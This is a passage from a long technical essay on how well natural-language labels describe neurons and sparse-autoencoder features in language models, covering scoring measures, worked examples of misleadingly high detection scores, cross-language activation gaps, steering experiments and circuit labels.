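Like any estimate, a label would need a margin of error and a comparison with a null control. For the comparison, a researcher could label the features of $B$ random networks and count the number $k$ whose average score is at least as high as the trained network's. The p-value is

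$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one processor for each version of their largest model, so 20 random versions would take about 1,400 hours. Because the test would apply to the average score, a low p-value would show that training made some difference to the labels, but not which labels describe something the network learned.

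The paper also asks researchers to report when several explanations fit equally well. For example, a researcher who has tested the layer 29 feature only on ordinary web text should report both "coffee" and "the letters *coff*" as labels, until tests on passages about coffins rule out "coffee". Adding questions can never increase the number of explanations that answer every question correctly, but it may not reduce that number to one.

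These standards are for testing claims, and the paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate ideas. Someone browsing a feature database for something to investigate doesn't need 20 random networks. A label from that search becomes a problem when a paper reports it as a finding.

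## How well labels predict when a feature is active

The share of passages that a reader of a label gets wrong can depend more on which passages the researcher chooses than on the label. In one common type of test, a reader can correctly predict whether a feature is active about 95 percent of the time, even though the feature is inactive on nine out of ten passages that its label fits.

### How researchers score a label

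Most tests of labels compare the feature's activation on each passage with a 1 if the label fits that passage or a 0 if it doesn't. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes 19 existing methods in this way. The methods differ in which inputs they use, who or what decides whether the label fits, and how they turn the comparison into a score.

OpenAI scored its 2023 neuron labels by *simulation*. A language model reads the label and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of a text. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$ and $s_i$ is the predicted one, the score is the correlation

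$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(s_i - \mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a list and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

*Detection* is the simpler test in which a scorer model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. Usually half of the passages do, and the score is then

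$$\text{detection} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r + 1 - f),$$

where $r$ is the share of active passages that the label fits (its recall) and $f$ is the share of inactive passages that it fits. EleutherAI point out that this is an easier task than simulation, so smaller and faster models can do it reliably. Paulo and colleagues also use *fuzzing*, the test of marked tokens that Heap and colleagues ran on random networks. A label that only gives the general subject of a passage might do well on detection but badly on fuzzing.

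The oldest method is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. The crowdworkers who rated four labels for each vision neuron did this. The score is the share of those inputs that the label fits. To see what it leaves out, let $a_i$ and $c_i$ both be 0 or 1, for whether the feature is active on input $i$ and whether the label fits it. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

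Inputs on which the neuron is inactive ($a_i = 0$) don't affect recall. The raters never see these inputs, so they can't notice when a label also fits thousands of them. For example, the label "an image" would get a perfect rating for every vision neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six photos (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on the pets. "Pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, so ratings don't separate the right label from one that is too broad. Precision doesn't separate it from labels that are too narrow, since "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have a precision of 1. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs where the label fits and the neuron is active by the number where at least one of these is true. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

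Ratings of top examples measure only part of recall, because they leave out weaker activations, such as the "buffer" feature's activations on "Buffy".

### A label that scores 95 percent

Suppose a feature responds to penalty shoot-outs, mostly in football but sometimes in ice hockey, and an explainer model has labelled it "football". In a collection of a million passages, 10,000 are about football. The feature is active on 1,000 passages, 900 of them about football.

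| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About football | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| Not about football | 100 | 989,900 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The label's recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 percent. Its precision is 900 out of 10,000, or 9 percent. If we treat the feature as simply on or off, the correlation over all the passages is

$$\rho = \frac{0.0009 - 0.001 \times 0.01}{\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.28.$$

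The label fits 90 percent of the passages that activate the feature and only 0.9 percent of random inactive ones. In a detection test with equal numbers of each, it would score $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.900 + 0.991)$, or about 95 percent. The table compares "football" with the correct label.

| Measure | "Football" | "Penalty shoot-outs" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 100% |
| Precision | 9% | 100% |
| Correlation, all passages | 0.28 | 1.00 |
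| Correlation, half active and half inactive | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Detection, half active and half inactive | 95% | 100% |

The detection score is high because football is rare in random text. With ten inactive passages, there is a 91 percent chance that none is about football, in which case the test can't show that the label is too broad. If all the inactive passages were about football, the label would score 45 percent, which is worse than guessing.

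When the feature is active, a reader who concludes that the passage is about football will be right 90 percent of the time. Mistakes come from assuming that the feature is active whenever a passage is about football. Someone who uses it to count football passages will find only about a tenth of them. Seeing that it is inactive tells a reader almost nothing, since the probability that the passage is about football falls only from 1 percent to 0.91 percent. A reader who concludes that the network uses this feature to represent football in general will be wrong, and will overlook its connection to shoot-outs.

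Researchers could estimate precision from a balanced test if they corrected for how rare the feature is. If $\pi$ is the share of all passages that activate it, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

But they would need to measure $f$ very accurately. With $\pi = 0.001$ and $r = 0.9$, a label that fits 0.9 percent of inactive passages has a precision of about 9 percent, whereas one that fits none has a precision of 100 percent. Fifty random inactive passages can't reliably distinguish these cases, but 10,000 would be enough, since about 90 of them would be about football in the first case.

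Balanced tests with few passages are still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) applies one to a language model built to have few active neurons at a time. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons from its top-activating contexts, then classified ten active and ten inactive examples. The paper reports an average score of 0.866, which is 43 percent higher than for an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well. The test was the same for both models, so the comparison is some evidence that the new model's neurons are easier to describe, but it doesn't show how many descriptions are like "football".

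### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct labels less accurate and checking whether the score fell. In the Missing Labels Test, they randomly removed half of the inputs that a correct label fits, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they doubled the list of inputs by adding random ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of neurons in both tests. It had to pass for both real neurons from vision and language models and idealised neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

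They also looked at neurons with known functions, such as a neuron in an image classifier's final layer that stands for a particular class. A good measure should score a neuron's correct label above the incorrect ones. The last column of the table shows how well each measure did this, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The other two columns give the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

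| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half top examples | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Only correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity and AUPRC passed. Balanced accuracy, which a detection test estimates when it uses equal numbers of active and inactive examples, failed the Extra Labels Test.

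The failures occur mostly because the features are rarely active. When a neuron was active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels. For a feature that is active on 1 passage in 1,000, doubling the number of passages that a perfect label fits lowers the label's correlation from 1 to 0.71, but its balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995. This matters especially for SAE features, which are rarely active.

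The last two rows of the table use the same formula on different samples. In the last row, half the inputs came from the 0.2 percent that activated the neuron most and half were random, similar to the mix OpenAI used for simulation. This change alone turned the best measure for known neurons into one of the worst. Oikarinen and colleagues think this kind of sampling also explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even in labels with very high simulation scores.

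Real labels don't gain or lose inputs at random when they are wrong. To check whether this mattered, the team replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, because it shows that a measure responds to errors but doesn't establish what score a label needs before someone can rely on it.

### The same words in opposite directions

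Papers also use similar words for different measures, depending on whether they treat the label as a prediction about the feature or the feature as a detector of what the label describes. The most confusing term is "sensitivity", which in statistics is another name for recall. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) instead uses it for how reliably a feature is active on texts similar to its examples, which is close to the precision of a label. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports a "miss rate", the share of cases where a feature is inactive although the text's meaning should activate it.

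| Term | What it measures | Closest measure of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Of the inputs that activate a neuron, the share that the label fits | Recall |
| Precision (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Of the inputs that the label fits, the share that activate the neuron | Precision |
| Sensitivity (Tian and colleagues) | Of new texts resembling a feature's examples, the share that activate it | Precision |
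| Miss rate (Karne) | Of reworded or translated sentences, the share that fail to activate a feature | 1 minus precision |

The last two are only approximate because Tian and colleagues don't use labels at all, and Karne tests only sentences that activate the feature in English and Russian. "High recall" and "high sensitivity" can describe opposite strengths. For example, the "football" label has high recall, but its feature would have low sensitivity as a detector of football.

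### Looking for near misses

The simplest way to show that a label like "football" is too broad is to test it on passages about football that don't activate the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find such passages by looking for inactive sentences similar to the active ones. They report that these sentences are more effective at proving labels wrong, and that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad. They also replace the single phrase with a description made up of several components, which they refine step by step. This improved their labels, and such a description can cover both "buffer" and "Buffy".

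*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* takes the reasoning passages that most strongly activated a supposed reasoning feature and presents reworded versions that suppressed its activation. The researchers conclude that SAEs can pick out simple patterns that tend to occur alongside reasoning. A test on random inactive passages could easily miss this problem, because few of them would contain reasoning in different words.

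Labels can also fail without any near misses. In a small experiment posted online in 2026, labels for 40 features from Google's Gemma 3 27B scored close to chance on both detection and fuzzing. The author labelled each feature from its top five examples and tested the label on the next ten. One feature's top three examples were about selling products on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website, but its eighth was about an Indian bandit. The label may have been too narrow, or the feature may have no short description. The test may also have been faulty, since it covered only 40 features and the scores were far below those in other studies.

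### What human raters found

Having people check a label against every image in a large collection is too expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking one label against 50,000 images would cost about $600. The paper introduces a cheaper way to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether an image contains what the neuron's label describes.

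One evaluation method oversamples images that probably matter most for the correlation, such as those that strongly activate the neuron and seem to fit the label. The vision model SigLIP provides the initial estimate of fit. The method then multiplies each image's contribution by $p/q$, where $p$ is the image's probability of appearing in an ordinary random sample and $q$ is its probability of appearing in this one. An image ten times as likely to appear therefore counts a tenth as much. Balanced detection tests also oversample active passages but usually omit this correction.

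The raters were another problem, because they made mistakes on about 23 percent of images. Suppose a label fits 50 of 50,000 images. A single rater with that error rate would correctly pick out about 38 of them, along with more than 11,000 that the label doesn't fit. The team therefore combined several ratings using Bayes' rule. If a label fits 5 percent of images and three raters independently say that it fits a particular one, the probability that they are right is

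$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.77^3}{0.05 \times 0.77^3 + 0.95 \times 0.23^3} \approx 0.66.$$

Even a unanimous vote leaves a one-in-three chance of error. The team could often do better by using SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of the flat 5 percent.

The main study used five methods to label each of 200 neurons from two image classifiers. For each pair of neuron and label, three people rated each of 180 images. Even the best method had an average correlation of about 0.2.

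For rare concepts, the correlation between two on-or-off lists is roughly the square root of precision times recall. A correlation of 0.2 could come from a label with 20 percent precision and 20 percent recall, or from one with 90 percent recall and about 4 percent precision. Real activations vary in strength, and rater errors may lower the scores, so these figures only give a sense of scale. Still, a label shown next to ten matching photos gives readers the impression of a much closer match.

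The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two recent methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The team thinks these two methods focus too much on top examples, which makes their labels too specific, and that their labels vary more in quality. In language models, however, near misses tend to reveal labels that are too broad, so relying on top examples may cause opposite errors in different settings.

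Part of the problem may be that one phrase isn't enough. An earlier paper by the same team, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), compared single concepts with weighted combinations such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". For one version of Linear Explanations, using an average of 4.4 concepts instead of one raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.29 on one classifier's neurons, with SigLIP as the judge. The longer labels are more accurate but harder to read and remember. The team also notes that methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, which tend to have a clearer single meaning than these neurons.

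### Features that are inactive when they should be active

When a feature is inactive on a passage that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the feature misses some cases of the concept it represents. Tian and colleagues tried to measure the second problem alone by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. For a feature that is active on "watermelon", the new texts mentioned watermelons in other situations. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

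They sampled 10,000 features from a public SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, which would look excellent in a database, 82 (6 percent) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2 percent) on a fifth or fewer. Each feature was tested on ten texts, so the individual scores are imprecise. Some of the 82 probably belong just above the 50 percent cutoff, and some features above it probably belong below.

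Some generated texts may have failed to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini imitated the feature's real examples badly. People checked this by comparing new texts with the real examples, without knowing where the new texts came from. They judged 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of real activating texts. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features.

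The sample may make features look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped being active once the original examples were shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000. They warn that this may favour simple features. Labels could also do worse than these scores suggest. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

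One cause of gaps is *feature absorption*, which Chanin and others had described earlier. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. A text about algebra could activate both, but training penalises extra activity. The SAE can avoid the extra activity by building the general direction for mathematics into the algebra feature. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on algebra, even though it is active on geometry and statistics.

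A mathematics feature that doesn't activate on algebra would probably still be labelled "mathematics", since nothing in its examples shows that algebra is missing. Someone who sees this feature inactive on a page of equations could conclude that the model hasn't recognised the page as mathematics, when a separate algebra feature carries that information. A better explainer model wouldn't necessarily help, because it would have to detect what is absent from the examples. Tian and colleagues also found that larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. Absorption could be part of the reason, since a larger SAE has room for more specialised features.

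### One language, two scripts

Gaps can also depend on the alphabet a text is written in. Serbian is useful for studying this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one into the other without changing the words. Karne took 300 sentences from news, travel guides and children's reference books, in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets. The features came from public SAEs for Gemma 3 27B, with labels from Neuronpedia.

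Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. These versions share little except their meaning, so such a feature probably responds to something about the content. Karne kept the features whose labels described content, such as "political leaders", and checked whether they were also active on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which they were inactive.

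| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Features in layer 53 missed 30.1 percent of the Serbian versions on average, about four times the rate for reworded English. The "political leaders" feature was active on a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

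The fourfold gap is partly due to selecting only features that were active on the English original, since a reworded English sentence is closer to that original than a Serbian translation is. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper limits. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. In layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin (95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), while in layer 16 there was no clear difference.

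Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that the model saw most in training. English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of web pages in a large public archive, compared with 6 to 7 percent for Russian and less than 0.3 percent for Serbian. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but three languages are too few to establish it, especially since Russian and Serbian are closely related.

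The results reflect the features more than the wording of their labels. Miss rates were almost the same whether Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash Lite wrote the labels, and they barely changed when features whose labels weren't about content were included. Karne also didn't require the label to fit each sentence. But most readers would take "political leaders" to cover mentions of leaders in any language. If someone used a "violent content" feature to monitor Serbian messages, inactivity could mean that the messages were harmless or that they were in Cyrillic.

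Karne proposes taking the examples used to write labels from several languages, or adding a warning when a feature responds differently to equivalent texts. The warning seems more useful to readers, because a feature can be active in several languages and still be inactive on many sentences in each. Another feature may respond to those sentences, so one feature's inactivity doesn't show that the model has failed to understand them.

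### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available language model. These did well on three tests. The AI agents that wrote the descriptions could run experiments, so they had more information than an explainer model that reads a fixed set of examples.

The descriptions reach 95 percent detection accuracy against random text, about the same as the "football" label, so this figure alone is not enough to tell whether they are precise or ten times too broad. Features of random networks can also get high label scores. The other two tests are harder, and their results make it less likely that the descriptions are that broad.

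In the simulation test, a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the predictions then stand in for the real activations. To judge the predictions by their effect, the researchers compare the damage when they remove the neuron's activity (an *ablation*) with the damage that remains when they use the predictions instead. If $D_0$ is the damage from the ablation, $D_s$ is what remains with the predictions, and $D_{\min}$ is the least that could remain under the procedure, the score is

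$$\frac{D_0 - D_s}{D_0 - D_{\min}}.$$

The descriptions recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. This requires predictions that are high on the right tokens and by roughly the right amount, not just a correct guess about the subject of a passage. Large errors on tokens that affect the model's output reduce the recovery most. With the "football" label, a model might predict activity on every mention of a goal or a team, even if the neuron is active only when a player steps up to take a penalty.

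The 73 percent figure applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these have most of the influence, and report that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. This is a good reason to focus on strong activations when explaining typical behaviour. However, an average over ordinary text could hide a few cases where weak activations matter, so the result is less reassuring when looking for rare behaviour.

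In the third test, text written from the descriptions activated features more strongly than any text in 10 billion tokens. This test requires the model to produce the right details itself, whereas the judge in a detection test only has to recognise suitable passages among unrelated ones. Someone who had the label "football" and wrote about typical matches would activate the shoot-out feature with only about 9 percent of their passages. To beat the strongest example in 10 billion tokens, they would probably need to know that the feature responds to shoot-outs.

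The test can still miss triggers that a description leaves out. Oikarinen and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* against relying only on newly generated inputs, because such tests favour labels that are too narrow. Detection partly offsets this, since passages that activate the neuron but don't fit the description lower the score. Near misses would be the most direct check on whether a description is too broad.

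Goodfire also has a commercial interest in these results because it sells an interpretability product, Silico, which it advertises on its research pages, including *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). This is no reason to dismiss the figures, but it makes replication by other groups more valuable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a related study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether descriptions help people find useful neurons. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in openly available models to detect harmful text, without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap based their choices on the neurons' top-activating passages and contributions to the model's output as well as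 the descriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the success was due to the descriptions.

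## Whether a label describes what a feature does

A label can predict a feature's activations perfectly and still give no information about how the feature affects the model's output. The label "basketball" could mean that the feature is active on text about basketball, or that it makes the model more likely to write about basketball. Either can be true without the other, and most labels are based only on evidence for the first.

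The label "coffee" describes both what activates the layer 18 feature and what the feature does to the model's output, whereas the automated description of the "John" neuron leaves out the name it promotes. In an SAE, what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does, because its activity depends on the encoder, while its effect also depends on its decoder direction.

### Labels for GPT-2 XL

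In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's neuron labels in two ways. They first took a random sample of 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on simulation, putting them in the top 0.6 percent. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that refer to the concept and on no others.

To find inputs that fit a label without activating the neuron, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each one. To find words that activated the neuron but didn't fit the label, they searched a large collection of text for activating words and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fit them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found that over 95 percent were valid.

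The labels had an average precision of 64 percent and an average recall of 50 percent. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a Wednesday evening and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday. Within this top group, labels with higher simulation scores did no better (the correlation was −0.1).

The second test asked whether changing neurons changes the model's behaviour in the way the label suggests. Suppose the label is "years", and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and insert that number into the run about 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Write $M(b)$ for the model's answer to a prompt $b$, and $a(s)$ for the neuron's activation on another prompt $s$. The label passes on this pair if

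$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s),$$

where the subscript means that $a(s)$ has replaced the neuron's own activation.

Huang and colleagues ran this test on four concepts that cover about 80,000 of the labels: numbers, verbs, times and places. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked neurons by GPT-4's confidence that the label applied and swapped the activations of the top 1 percent, then the top 6 percent, and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons and with neurons chosen because they were active on the relevant words and little else.

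On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label changed the answers no more often than random neurons did. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

This is strong evidence against using these labels to choose which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that a neuron's activity is unrelated to its effect, because the neurons chosen by their activations did affect the answers. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of them accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The researchers picked these neurons using the test inputs themselves, which gave them an unfair advantage over neurons chosen by label. Even so, the comparison suggests that many labels failed the second test partly because they were already inaccurate descriptions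 of when the neurons were active. Hundreds of neurons may also jointly produce the effect, so failing to find a single decisive one doesn't mean that each does nothing.

Some labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, though far fewer people could read them.

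### Steering a feature by different amounts

Later work has mostly supported the distinction between activity and effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) summarise two examples from 2025 in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels written from a feature's inputs do not capture its effect on outputs, and they wrote labels from that effect instead. Arad and colleagues found that features rarely score well on both their inputs and their outputs.

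Labels and effects can match under favourable conditions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, such as "Mary" in the sentence about Mary, John and the shop. They built features with known meanings by averaging. The feature for "the indirect object is John", for example, was

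$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{John}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{the indirect object is John}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}],$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activations at one place in the circuit. The descriptions of these features agreed with their effects. Some SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind allowed the researchers to edit the names about as well. But this is a narrow task, and the team knew from earlier work which facts about a sentence mattered to the model.

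When researchers check a label by steering, they often raise or lower the feature by one typical amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this can miss much of what the feature does. They steered features by many amounts, adding $c\,\mathbf{d}$ to the model's activations on every token, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's unit-length direction and $c$ is the amount.

Their clearest case is a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They had labelled it, based on its top examples, as disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons to humans. They steered the feature by different amounts, asked the model questions such as what fascinates it, and collected 36 answers at each amount.

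| Steering amount | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that mostly say "we" |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% |

At −400 and +400, the text became very repetitive, so those rows show little about the feature. At −200, the vocabulary was almost as varied as normal, but the text had shifted to the first-person "we".

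Every answer at −200 used the "we" voice, and 61 percent also contained a disclaimer, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen overstate the effect when they describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer. The label seems incomplete rather than wrong. Lowering the feature makes disclaimers less common, as a reader would expect, but the reader would not guess from the label that the model would also start saying "we".

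A similar feature in the small model Qwen3 1.7B, labelled "AI self-disclaimer", gave stranger but less reliable results. Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions such as whether it was sentient. Lowering the feature by 500 reduced this to 72.9 percent, and raising it by 500 reduced it further, to 34.4 percent. At +500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead of disclaiming feelings, but much of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers were reasonably varied and free of repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

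The researchers then had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 label this feature again from two kinds of samples. Two independent runs read four of the feature's top examples, and both wrote labels about introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth. Two other runs read 12 outputs from the model at +500, and both wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The researchers did not tell any of the runs whether the samples came from a steered model.

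The two kinds of new label differ, but by less than the original label suggests. Both concern introspection, and neither mentions disclaimers, although half of the top examples began with one. Some of the difference between "AI self-disclaimer" and the label from steered text therefore comes from how the first labeller summarised the examples. "Any topic" also partly reflects the choice of prompts, because the steered outputs included attempts at a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre, while all of the top examples came from questions that invited introspection. Steering added evidence that the feature could bring a contemplative tone into a recipe.

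Labels can be even less informative about what features do together. When the researchers lowered three Qwen features at once, labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", the model's recipe for tomato soup kept its layout but filled up with invented words and codes. Such nonsense appeared in 7 of 72 outputs. It appeared in none of 360 outputs when they lowered five other sets of three features by the same amount, though this damaged the text in other ways.

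A reader would hardly expect a feature labelled "wonder/cosmos" to matter for soup, and in ordinary use it may not. The combined change was more than half the typical size of the model's activations, so the experiment tested the model far outside its normal range.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give no estimate of how often labels miss an effect like this. They screened 50 Qwen features automatically and found one candidate, which turned out to produce gibberish. Their screening rule would also have missed the disclaimer feature, so the search can't show that such cases are rare.

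### What the weights show

Researchers can also look for a feature's effect by examining its weights instead of steering. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes each feature as a pair of directions, an encoder direction that reads from the model's activations and a decoder direction that writes to them.

Comparing a feature's encoder direction with the model's token embeddings shows which tokens tend to activate it. Passing its decoder direction through the weights that score each possible next token shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Neither step needs example texts or an explainer model.

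Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Judged by their outputs, about 24 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B qualify. These percentages depend on cut-offs the researchers chose, so the remaining features aren't necessarily meaningless.

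In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers favour a coherent set of output tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer do. Features that are coherent on the input side are common only in the early layers. A feature labelled "coffee" would therefore be more likely to recognise the word if it is in an early layer, and to help the model write it if it is in a late one.

Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Such a feature might change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, without favouring any particular output. A label about the subject of the text would not describe this role, even if it predicted the feature's activations perfectly.

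To check these readings, Liu and Deng removed features on the prompts that activated them most. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did. Removing features whose weights linked them to attention also disturbed attention far more than removing comparison features did. The method is good at finding direct effects on the output or on the next layer's attention, but a feature could also affect the output through several later layers, which its weights alone would not show clearly.

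### Labels on circuits

A circuit connects many features, so its interpretation depends on many labels at once. Anthropic researchers have developed a way to draw such circuits for a single prompt, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe. They train a set of features, similar to SAE features, to imitate the layers' neurons. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's output. If a feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to a later feature $t$ has strength $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is

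$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes include features and whose arrows show these contributions. Even after the researchers remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. To make sense of it, they label the features by hand and group those with similar roles into named supernodes.

Some labels make clear whether they describe what a feature responds to or what it does. In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The attribution graph for this prompt has a supernode called "Digital", which is active on that word, and another called "say DAG", which promotes that output. The word "say" indicates that the second label describes an effect.

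A supernode's name can still leave out much of what its features respond to. In a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for other celebrities and a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The researchers include such features because they share something relevant to the prompt. This grouping is reasonable for explaining how the model gets to "basketball" here, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model has a group of features devoted to Michael Jordan.

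Mistakes also add up. Suppose that an explanation has five nodes and each label is right with probability 0.8. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

Someone who checked one label at random would probably find it correct, even though the whole explanation is wrong about two times in three. For the explanation to be right 80 percent of the time, each label would have to be right about 96 percent of the time. The main conclusion can still be right when one label is wrong, if the conclusion doesn't depend on that node.

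Labelling errors are unlikely to be independent. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes label a feature partly by looking at the features connected to it. Those connections are useful evidence about the feature's role, but they also allow one mistaken label to influence the labels of neighbouring features. Labels that fit together into a coherent story are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers may have chosen some of them to fit the story.

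Interventions provide a better check. In one experiment, researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. When they reversed the activations of a supernode for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. But when they did the same to the supernode for 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest. The researchers advise readers to treat such patterns with caution.

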